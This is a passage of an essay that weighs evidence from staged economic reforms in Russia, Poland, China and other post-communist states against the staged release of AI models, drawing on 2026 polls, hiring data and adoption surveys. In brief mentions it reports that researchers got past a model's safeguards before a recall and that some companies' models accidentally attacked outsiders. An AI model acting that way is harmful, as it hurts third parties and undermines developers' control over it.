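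A promise of compensation could change the vote. If each of the 60 winners agreed to pay $110, each of the 40 losers would get $165, and a worker in the import-competing industries would expect to gain about $7 overall. But once the reform has happened, the winners are a majority and could vote to stop paying, so workers who foresee this will vote against the reform despite the promise.

### What steps do to the vote

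Suppose the government first opens only one of the import-competing industries, which has 15 workers. Five gain and ten lose. If the five have something obvious in common, such as a technical qualification, the 45 workers still waiting can tell whether they will gain or lose. Fifteen of them will now support the reform, along with the five winners and the 40 exporters, and the vote to continue passes by 60 to 40. If the winners have nothing obvious in common, all 45 still expect to lose, and the vote fails by 55 to 45.

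A step can therefore build support by showing people how they themselves are likely to fare, which good average results alone cannot do. If a developer reported only that an AI tool had raised output at its first hundred customers, individual workers would learn very little about their own prospects.

Steps can also weaken opposition even if nobody learns anything from them. When the government opens one industry, the 15 workers there may object, but the 45 in other industries have nothing at stake yet. If those 45 don't join the opposition, the 40 exporters win easily. The government can repeat this with the next 15 workers, and eventually complete a reform that the 60 workers would have rejected as a single package. The workers lose as much as they would have if every industry had opened at once, so weak opposition to a staged reform does not prove that the steps made it less harmful.

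Nobody votes on an AI model before its release, so Fernandez and Rodrik's first case does not apply directly. Companies release a model, and voters react later through elections and demands for regulation. Fernandez and Rodrik's second case is more relevant, since people may welcome a technology while they still hope to gain from it and turn against it when they find that they do not.

### Losing confidence halfway

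In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that voters may choose a radical reform, knowing that it will hurt, because they expect to be better off soon. In his account, unemployment and high prices come before the benefits. As voters lose confidence, they turn against the reform, and the government slows it down or partly reverses it.

An invented example shows how much support for reform depends on confidence in the government's promises. A household consumes 100 a year under the old system. The government promises that reform will bring 75 in the first year, 85 in the second, 115 in the third and 125 in each of the next two. If the promise is false, consumption will stay at 85 from the second year on. Over five years, the household consumes 525 if the promise is true and 415 if it is false, compared with 500 under the old system. It should support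 the reform only if it thinks the promise is at least 77% likely to be true.

After two years the worst is over. The household would get 365 over the remaining three years if the promise is true and 255 if it is false, while going back would bring 300 even if it cost nothing. The household should now continue as long as it thinks the promise is at least 41% likely to be true. So voters who expected the hard years have no reason to change their minds because of them. They turn against the reform only if they stop believing the people who promised the recovery, which can easily happen to someone who has just lost a job.

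Przeworski thought radical programmes would usually take reform further in a democracy, even if voters would have preferred gradual ones, because a government that goes a long way and then retreats a little still ends up ahead. Merlevede and Schoors' estimates of the harm done by reversals make this strategy less attractive, though a partial retreat would do less harm than a complete one.

### Voters in 1993

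Russia's voters seem to have behaved as Przeworski expected. In a referendum in April 1993, fifteen months after the government freed most prices, about 53% approved of Yeltsin's social and economic policies. In the parliamentary election that December, Gaidar's party got only about 15% of the party-list vote. Vladimir Zhirinovsky's ultranationalist party came first with 23%, and the Communists got 12%. Gaidar left the government the following January.

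But voters could have been angry about more than the speed of reform. Prices had risen about ninefold during 1993, which supporters of rapid reform blamed on loose credit. In October Yeltsin had sent tanks against the parliament building. The reformers had also split into several competing parties. This heavy defeat did not stop privatisation, and the voucher programme continued until the following summer.

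In Poland, a party of former communists and its rural allies won the election of September 1993. Together they received about 36% of the vote but almost two thirds of the seats, because many small parties on the right fell short of the threshold for entering parliament. The economy had been growing for more than a year, but unemployment was still climbing towards 16%.

The winners had criticised the costs of reform, but they kept the market economy. Their government applied to join the European Union in 1994 and started the long-delayed mass privatisation scheme in 1995. Polish voters could vote the reformers out without reversing their policies, partly because the former communists had accepted most of those policies.

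The experience of Poland's neighbours suggests that speed mattered less than unemployment. Hungary reformed gradually, and its former communists won an outright majority of seats in 1994, when unemployment was above 10%. The Czech Republic reformed quickly but kept unemployment below 5% for most of this period. Its governing parties narrowly lost their majority in 1996 but stayed in office. Three countries are too few to settle the question, and they differed in more than unemployment. Slantchev's finding that democracies kept reforming despite high unemployment also counts against the simplest version of the theory.

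### The Chinese protests of 1989

China faced a backlash even though it reformed gradually. In April 1989, students in Beijing gathered to mourn Hu Yaobang, a reformist former leader of the Communist Party. The gatherings grew into protests in many cities, and workers joined them. The protesters wanted a freer press and talks with the government, but they were also angry about inflation and about officials who resold quota goods. The students also demanded that leaders publish their own and their families' incomes. In early June the army cleared the streets of Beijing by force, killing at least several hundred people.

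Both sides in the argument over speed can use this history, because the inflation followed the abandoned big bang of 1988 but the profiteering came from the two-track system. The protests were also about political freedom, and most farmers, who had gained a great deal from the early reforms, took no part. The protests are therefore weak evidence of whether Chinese people would have preferred faster or slower reform. But they show that people who tolerate years of disruption can still be furious at those who use their positions to profit from it.

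### Whether people wanted privatised firms back

The best evidence on lasting attitudes comes from a face-to-face survey of 1,000 people in each of 28 post-communist countries in autumn 2006. Denisova, Eller and colleagues (2009), in *Who Wants To Revise Privatization?*, analysed a question about what should happen to most privatised companies. Respondents could say that the owners should keep the companies, that the owners should keep them if they paid what the assets were worth, or that the state should take them back, either for good or to resell them more transparently.

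On average, 46.7% of respondents wanted the state to take privatised companies back, either for good or to resell them. The figure ranged from 24.8% in the Czech Republic to 67.8% in Azerbaijan, and was above 50% in eleven countries. Most of these companies had been private for about a decade. If privatisation had been like the trade reforms in Taiwan and Chile, most of its opponents should have changed their minds by then.

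Denisova and colleagues found no reliable link between these attitudes and either the method of privatisation, such as vouchers or sales, or the number of years since. They admitted that their measures of method were crude, and none of their measures directly captured speed. Still, the Czech Republic had given away firms quickly and suffered from tunnelling, and its people were the least keen to take the firms back. Azerbaijan started its main programme several years later and had the most discontented public in the survey.

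Personal experience mattered more. People who had cut back on food, gone without wages or sold household goods during the transition were more likely to want the companies taken back. Homeowners and people who had become relatively richer were less likely to. The researchers also compared people with skills useful in a market economy, such as entrepreneurs and senior professionals, with everyone else. In the least democratic countries, about 70% of each group wanted the companies taken back. In the most democratic ones, about 25% of the skilled group and 40% of the rest did. The researchers suggest that skilled people gain from reform only when officials can't take the proceeds from them. But popular reforms may also help democracy to survive, so the statistics don't show which caused which.

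Many of the dissatisfied did not want state ownership. In *Who Wants to Revise Privatization and Why?* (2007), the same team reported that a majority favoured some revision that would leave companies in private hands. In *Everyone Hates Privatization, but Why?* (2011), they found that people who had suffered hardship were more likely both to prefer state property and to doubt that privatisation had been legitimate. A government could address doubts about legitimacy by charging the new owners for what they had received, without undoing the reform.

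Privatisation was also unpopular outside the former communist bloc. *Institutions and support for market reforms* cites 2003 surveys from 17 Latin American countries, in which almost two thirds of people said privatisation had not been beneficial. So Russia's methods can't fully explain the dislike of privatisation.

### What Americans thought of AI in 2026

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought protecting workers should be a high priority for the government. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed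 a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota who could imagine self-driving trucks running on his motorway around the clock.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. The voters Przeworski described put up with hard years because they believed in the recovery, but few Americans would accept a year of unemployment because an AI executive promised a recovery.

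Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly chosen Americans and found more people negative than positive about AI in every one, so the result does not come from one badly worded question. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. That ratio is more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021, although Pew described AI slightly differently then.

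The questions were about developing AI, so an answer of "too fast" does not necessarily mean that someone wants slower releases. Someone who wants companies to stop building stronger models may be no happier if they build them and keep them secret. Others may want new medicines as soon as possible but fear for their jobs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found people optimistic about scientific advances and worried about work, and reported that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

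No poll has yet isolated the effect of release pace, but the timing of existing polls offers a few clues. In early May, a month before Anthropic released Fable 5, 71% of Americans already thought AI was advancing too fast (YouGov, 2026). In a March Quinnipiac poll, 55% of people said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after a summer of powerful new models and one government recall, the figure was 53%. The year's abrupt releases don't seem to have changed people's views on this question. Other worries may have grown, as YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a rise in concern that September.

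The longer record counts against the expectation that gradual release wins people over. Between 2021 and 2026 the public got a series of steadily stronger models, much as OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment recommends, and attitudes became much more negative. Familiarity does not seem to have helped. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since 2024 and that about a quarter of adults used chatbots daily, yet more people expected AI to affect them badly than well. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a similar pattern across countries, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid of the future.

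None of this proves that using AI makes people fear it. Rich countries have more office jobs to lose, and people might have become even more hostile if companies had released the same models all at once. But developers have little evidence that releasing in steps will earn public support.

### Jobs that nobody loses

Gradual change may produce less opposition partly because it is harder to see who has lost. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. Actual white-collar employment is about 31.9 million, so the shortfall is between 4% and 5%. The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", rather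 than being laid off.

AI may be only part of the cause. The researchers also point to higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic. But other evidence also suggests that young people are the most affected. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that in the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment among workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Hiring began to fall almost at once, when ChatGPT could do few jobs well, so there was probably another cause too. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford institute SIEPR, concludes that AI's effect on total employment is probably small but may explain some of the difficulty that new graduates face.

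An accountancy firm with 100 employees might lose ten a year and normally hire ten replacements. If it suddenly gets an AI that can do the work of 40 people, it may dismiss 40 employees in a week. If the same abilities arrive in steps over four years, it can shrink to the same 60 employees by not replacing those who leave, without dismissing anyone.

The 40 people who lose their jobs know who they are and whom to blame. They can talk to a newspaper or a union, and the firm's payroll shows what each of them earned. The 40 who were never hired can't be identified. If 1,000 graduates would have applied for those posts, each has lost a 4% chance of a job, and most will never know it. A government with $2 million for compensation could give each dismissed employee $50,000. It could give each graduate only $2,000, which is far too little for those who would have got the jobs.

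Releasing capabilities in steps still does some good. A 55-year-old accountant who keeps a job until retirement has avoided a serious loss, while a graduate has more time to train for something else. But the firm's quiet four years would be a poor guide to how much harm the AI had done, so a government that used the number of protests or redundancies to decide whether to slow down would probably act too late.

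The losses are partly visible. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. People can notice that their whole year group is struggling even if nobody can say which jobs they would have had. They are likely to blame AI in general, since no particular company dismissed them.

Governments could help the losers without identifying them. Irwin and Brown report a proposal by Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. A graduate could apply for one of these jobs without proving that AI was the reason they lacked work. Graduates in accountancy might not want the jobs, but the help would reach people who had never been employed. Publishing figures on entry-level hiring with each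 stage of a release would also make the losses easier to see. According to the Burning Glass report, the share of vacancies that were entry-level had fallen 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that used AI widely, while it had hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

### Whether secrecy makes distrust worse

A company that withholds its best model is asking the public to trust it about something they can't examine. This could well add to the distrust that Quinnipiac measured, but people have many other reasons to distrust AI companies, and the poll did not ask for their reasons. The mathematicians who learned in September that OpenAI had solved more than 100 problems, but not which ones, had a specific complaint about secrecy, but most of the public has never had that experience.

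The reform record offers some indirect support. Chinese protesters wanted to know what their leaders' families were earning, and many people in the 2006 survey doubted that the new owners had acquired their companies fairly. In both cases people suspected insiders of secretly making money. A company that withholds a model to stop attackers from using it has a better reason, and the public may accept it. But the decision will be harder to explain if the company is also using the model to get further ahead of its competitors.

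Outside checks would probably do more to reduce the backlash than faster or slower releases. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of people supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. That is far more agreement than anyone has found on how fast AI should develop. The poll also suggests many people would tolerate a delay if someone other than the company decided when it ended.

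Pollsters could test this directly by describing the same AI model to everyone but telling a random half that the company will release it all at once and the other half that the company will release it in steps. Within each half, they could tell some people that outside inspectors have examined the model and others that the company has kept it secret. In a poll as large as the September one by the Associated Press and NORC, a difference of about six percentage points between the two halves would be too large to attribute to chance. People might react differently to a real release than to an imaginary one, but pollsters would at least be asking about releases rather than about AI in general.

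## Where the comparison between economic reform and AI release fails

Much of the evidence so far comes from governments that were giving up central planning. An AI developer has less control over the pace of release than those governments had over the pace of reform, its product keeps improving, and a few users can do great harm with it. Each of these differences affects how much weight to give the evidence from reform.

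### Rivals can end a delay

A government that freed its prices slowly had no competitor that could free them sooner. Some governments lost control of their reforms to their own firms and officials, as the Soviet Union did after 1988. But an AI developer can lose control of a gradual release to another company, which can release similar capabilities first without access to the developer's model.

Suppose a developer finishes capabilities worth 40 units and plans to release them in four equal steps, in months 0, 3, 6 and 9. A rival four months behind publishes an equivalent model in month 4. The public has 20 units by then and gets the other 20 at once. To keep the release gradual, a developer acting alone therefore has to complete all its steps before its rival catches up.

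Developers could agree to wait, but the agreement is more likely to fail the more of them there are. If each has an 80% chance of holding a capability back for a year, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold it back is about 33% with five developers (0.8⁵) and 11% with ten. Real decisions are not independent, since one release makes the other developers less willing to wait, and a law could bind them all. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, accepted that regulation could hold AI back, but thought this would generally require lasting global coordination and perhaps control over many separate actors. They thought that might be infeasible, because the incentives to deploy advanced AI are strong and training keeps getting cheaper.

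The leading companies seem to be close together. In early August 2026, Willison listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but not Google, as companies whose models had accidentally attacked outsiders. This is a crude measure, but it suggests that if only one company withheld such abilities, they would not stay scarce for long.

Cautious companies do not always lose to faster rivals, though. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how the self-driving car company Waymo expanded carefully and came to lead its industry. Its rival Cruise moved faster and lost its licence, which they think was a major reason it fell behind. But investigators can usually trace a crash to a particular car, whereas someone who falls for a fraudulent email seldom learns which model wrote it, so the careless developer may face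 no consequences. Without rules that cover every serious developer, competition favours shorter delays and quicker steps.

### People can decline a tool, up to a point

After Russia freed most prices in January 1992, factories could no longer buy at the old ones, whereas a company today can ignore a new AI model and its suppliers will still deliver. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found that about two thirds of British firms with ten or more employees reported not using AI in June 2026. In its earlier research, the most common obstacles included difficulty finding a use for AI, cost and a lack of expertise.

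This makes a sudden release less dangerous than a sudden price reform, at least for firms. Their workers have less choice. A translator cannot stop an agency from using AI, and the agency may have to use it once its competitors have halved their prices. Hospitals also have no say in whether attackers use AI against them.

### AI improves while it waits

If Russia had opened its market in 1995 instead of 1992, it would have been much the same kind of market. Waiting was harmful because the old system was decaying, but a government could use the extra years to train judges for a system whose main features it already knew. Withheld AI capabilities accumulate, so a regulator who spends a year preparing for one model may then face a different one.

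If society can prepare for 3 units of new capability a month and developers add 5, each month of waiting leaves it 2 units further behind. If developers stopped improving their models while they waited, each month would bring it 3 units closer to catching up. A delay is therefore much more useful when development slows too, or when defenders have a specific job to finish. Otherwise, this difference favours early and frequent releases over a long wait.

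### A few users can do most of the harm

Studies of reform mostly measured averages, such as output per person or deaths per thousand. Averages are a reasonable way to judge job losses, but they are a poor guide to misuse. If one person in a million would use a model for a serious attack, the chance that at least one of n users is such a person is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

| People with access | Chance of at least one attacker |
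|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | Almost 100% |

A trial with 100,000 users would have a 90% chance of including no attackers, even though a full release to 10 million would reach about ten of them. A first stage without an attack is therefore weak evidence that the next will be safe. Admitting ordinary users in batches only delays the problem. Vetting reduces it, and a check that kept out 99 of every 100 attackers would bring the last figure in the table back to 10%. But nobody can vet 10 million people thoroughly.

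The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model. A request for a persuasive email does not show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because that depends on what the sender does with it. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them. For biological weapons, the essay recommends checks when someone tries to buy the materials. On this view, withholding a model helps only by giving people time to strengthen such defences, and it backfires if defenders cannot use the model either.

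The recall of Claude Fable 5 supports part of this argument. Amazon's researchers quickly bypassed the model's safeguards, which fits the essay's claim that refusals are brittle. But Anthropic says its new classifier nearly always blocks the same technique, so controls close to the model can do more than the essay acknowledges. Defences further from the model can also take a very long time to build, as the open-source maintainers' backlog shows.

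Misuse is the strongest reason to withhold an AI capability, and the reform record offers almost no guidance on it. A few people could do great damage by misusing AI, as a few bankers did in Russia, but the bankers could take only what the state had made available to them.

### Steps that last weeks

The Chinese policy trials that Wang and Yang studied typically lasted a little over two years, whereas OpenAI planned to move GPT-6 Astra from selected organisations to paying customers in a few days. If a medical regulator needs 24 months to judge the effects of one release, and a developer takes a new step every three months, the developer will be starting its ninth step by the time the regulator has judged the first.

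Short steps can still reveal some faults. A developer can study how people use its model on the first day, whereas a Chinese official testing a farm policy had to wait for the harvest. But other effects take years to appear, and people may not know what to look for. *AI as Normal Technology* notes that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much each round of real-world driving could expand on the last. A later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says that most observers were surprised by the spread of AI companions and the "AI psychosis" associated with flattering chatbots. When the essay appeared in 2025, the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised, and a trial designed to detect it would have missed the spread of companions.

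Governments could learn faster than they do now. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), warns that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. It recommends following many indicators in real time, as quantitative traders do, and agreeing in advance on what would force a rethink, such as an AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help.

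With better monitoring, officials would learn of changes sooner, but a medical school would still need years to retrain its teachers. Most developers lead their rivals by far less than two years, so a developer that lengthened its steps to allow for this retraining would risk being overtaken. A government that wanted institutions to adapt between steps would therefore have to require longer steps from every developer.

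### Whether a sudden release has sudden effects

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the technology itself improves quickly, because new abilities have to be turned into products and firms then have to adopt them and reorganise their work around them. Their main precedent is electricity, whose benefits barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners saw little gain until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. Early use of generative AI was also light. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

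A sudden release can have gradual effects if firms take years to reorganise around new capabilities. Suppose a set of capabilities would change an economy by 100 units once every firm had fully reorganised around them, and firms make a fixed share of the remaining changes each year. The developer could release everything at once, or a quarter at the start of each of four years.

| Share of remaining changes made each year | Largest change in one year, single release | Largest change in one year, four steps |
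|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 8.6 |
| 80% | 80 | 25 |

Releasing AI capabilities in steps cuts the largest yearly change by more than two thirds when firms adopt them quickly. It hardly reduces the shock when firms adopt them slowly, because slow adoption already spreads the shock over many years. The case for staged release as a way to protect jobs therefore depends on adoption being fairly quick.

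The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI adoption will be fast because the most aggressive users set the pace. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a tool that predicts sepsis, but its doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. In one study the essay cites, 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It adds that language models are easy to fit into existing work, since a lawyer can consult one much as they would a paralegal. It also argues that adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces will matter most, and that there are few obstacles to adoption inside the companies.

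Some people go further and expect capable agents to remove the obstacles to their own adoption. Sarma and colleagues set out the case that such systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. Electric motors, by contrast, could not redesign the factories that used them. The economist Tyler Cowen takes a middle position in *human life in a post agi world talk*, where he doubts that absorbing strong AI will take 40 years but says "it's not just a year or two" either.

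Surveys from 2026 give very different figures for how many firms use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses a nationally representative survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports how many American businesses in a sample from the finance company Ramp paid for AI.

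| Firms | Share using AI | Depth of use |
|---|---|---|
| United States, November 2025 to January 2026 | 18%, or 32% weighted by employment | 57% of users had it in three or fewer business functions |
| Britain, ten or more employees, June 2026 | 35%, up from 12% in September 2023 | 10% of users called their use extensive |
| United States, Britain, Germany and Australia | 69% | Executives averaged 1.5 hours a week |
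| Ramp's American sample, September 2026 | 55.9% paid for it | Not measured |

The shares differ because executives may count any use, while payment records leave out free tools. But wherever researchers measured the depth of use, it was shallow. The average British user of AI used 1.4 kinds of AI technology in 2023 and 1.6 in 2026. Nine in ten of the executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

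American firms also adopted AI slightly more slowly than they had planned. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that more than 20% expected to use it in the first half of the year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put actual use between 17% and 20% from December to May. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that the share of respondents whose companies were scaling up their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year at companies with revenue above $1 billion, but stayed at 22% at smaller companies.

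Job losses seem to be linked more to firms reorganising around AI than to workers using it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found AI-related job cuts at only 2% of firms. These cuts were more common where firms had put AI into more parts of the business and invested more in it, but were not clearly linked to workers using AI for individual tasks. These are correlations, but they fit the view that job losses come some time after a release.

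The best evidence for fast adoption comes from programming. In February, Willison quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport surveyed more than 300 software developers and found that most had switched from writing code to instructing agents.

Yet the industry's output has changed much less than its working habits. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite a study of 100,000 developers in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. Their explanation is that people still have to decide what to build, check the result and answer for it. If writing code takes a share s of the work and becomes eight times faster, total output is multiplied by

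1/(1 − s + s/8)

A 30% increase in releases implies that s, the share of time originally spent writing code, is about 26%. Even if writing code took no time at all, releases would rise by only 36%. This calculation is rough, since producing eight times as many lines is not the same as working eight times as fast. It also assumes that AI will not take over the deciding and checking, which the other side expects it to do. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that societies can choose to keep people accountable however capable the models become, but a company under pressure from cheaper rivals may choose otherwise.

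Some employers are cutting staff before they adopt AI. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2% had made them because of AI already in place. Chinese shoppers likewise reacted to the planned price reform of 1988 before any price had changed. Withholding a model does little for workers who have already lost their jobs because of what their employers expect it to do.

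For the economy as a whole, the 2026 figures support Narayanan and Kapoor. But they don't show what will happen once agents can do most of the work of fitting themselves into a firm, and most of the surveys ended before the public had used the summer's models for long. Sarma and colleagues think the dispute may stay open until people can watch much more capable systems face these obstacles. Attackers have no departments to reorganise, so a release can reach them in a day and take five years to reach an insurance company's claims office.

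### Which findings carry over

| Finding from economic reform | For AI releases | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders profit while access is partial | Survives | It depends on who has access, not on who sets the pace |
| Trials in favoured places exaggerate the benefits | Survives | Developers also choose their first users |
| Large firms need a regulator before they change hands | Survives for dangerous capabilities | Attackers adopt at once |
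| Employers can absorb only so many displaced workers at a time | Weaker | Firms reorganise slowly, so jobs disappear later than the release |
| Each step shows planners how to take the next | Weaker | Steps last weeks and many effects take years |
| Steps that a government postpones may never happen | Weaker | A rival can release what one developer withholds |
| Ending the plan breaks supply chains | Does not apply | Existing suppliers and contracts remain |
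| Connected reforms work only together | Mostly does not apply | Most AI capabilities are useful on their own |

If agents did learn to install themselves, the limit on absorbing workers would apply in full again, and rich countries might be badly placed. Sachs and Woo argued that China could staff its new firms from its farms. A country whose office workers are losing their jobs has no comparable reserve of workers, so its new firms would have to hire the displaced ones. Starting conditions would probably matter again too, as they did across the Soviet bloc.

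Security is the main exception to the last row, because a model that finds software flaws helps defenders little until someone can repair those flaws.
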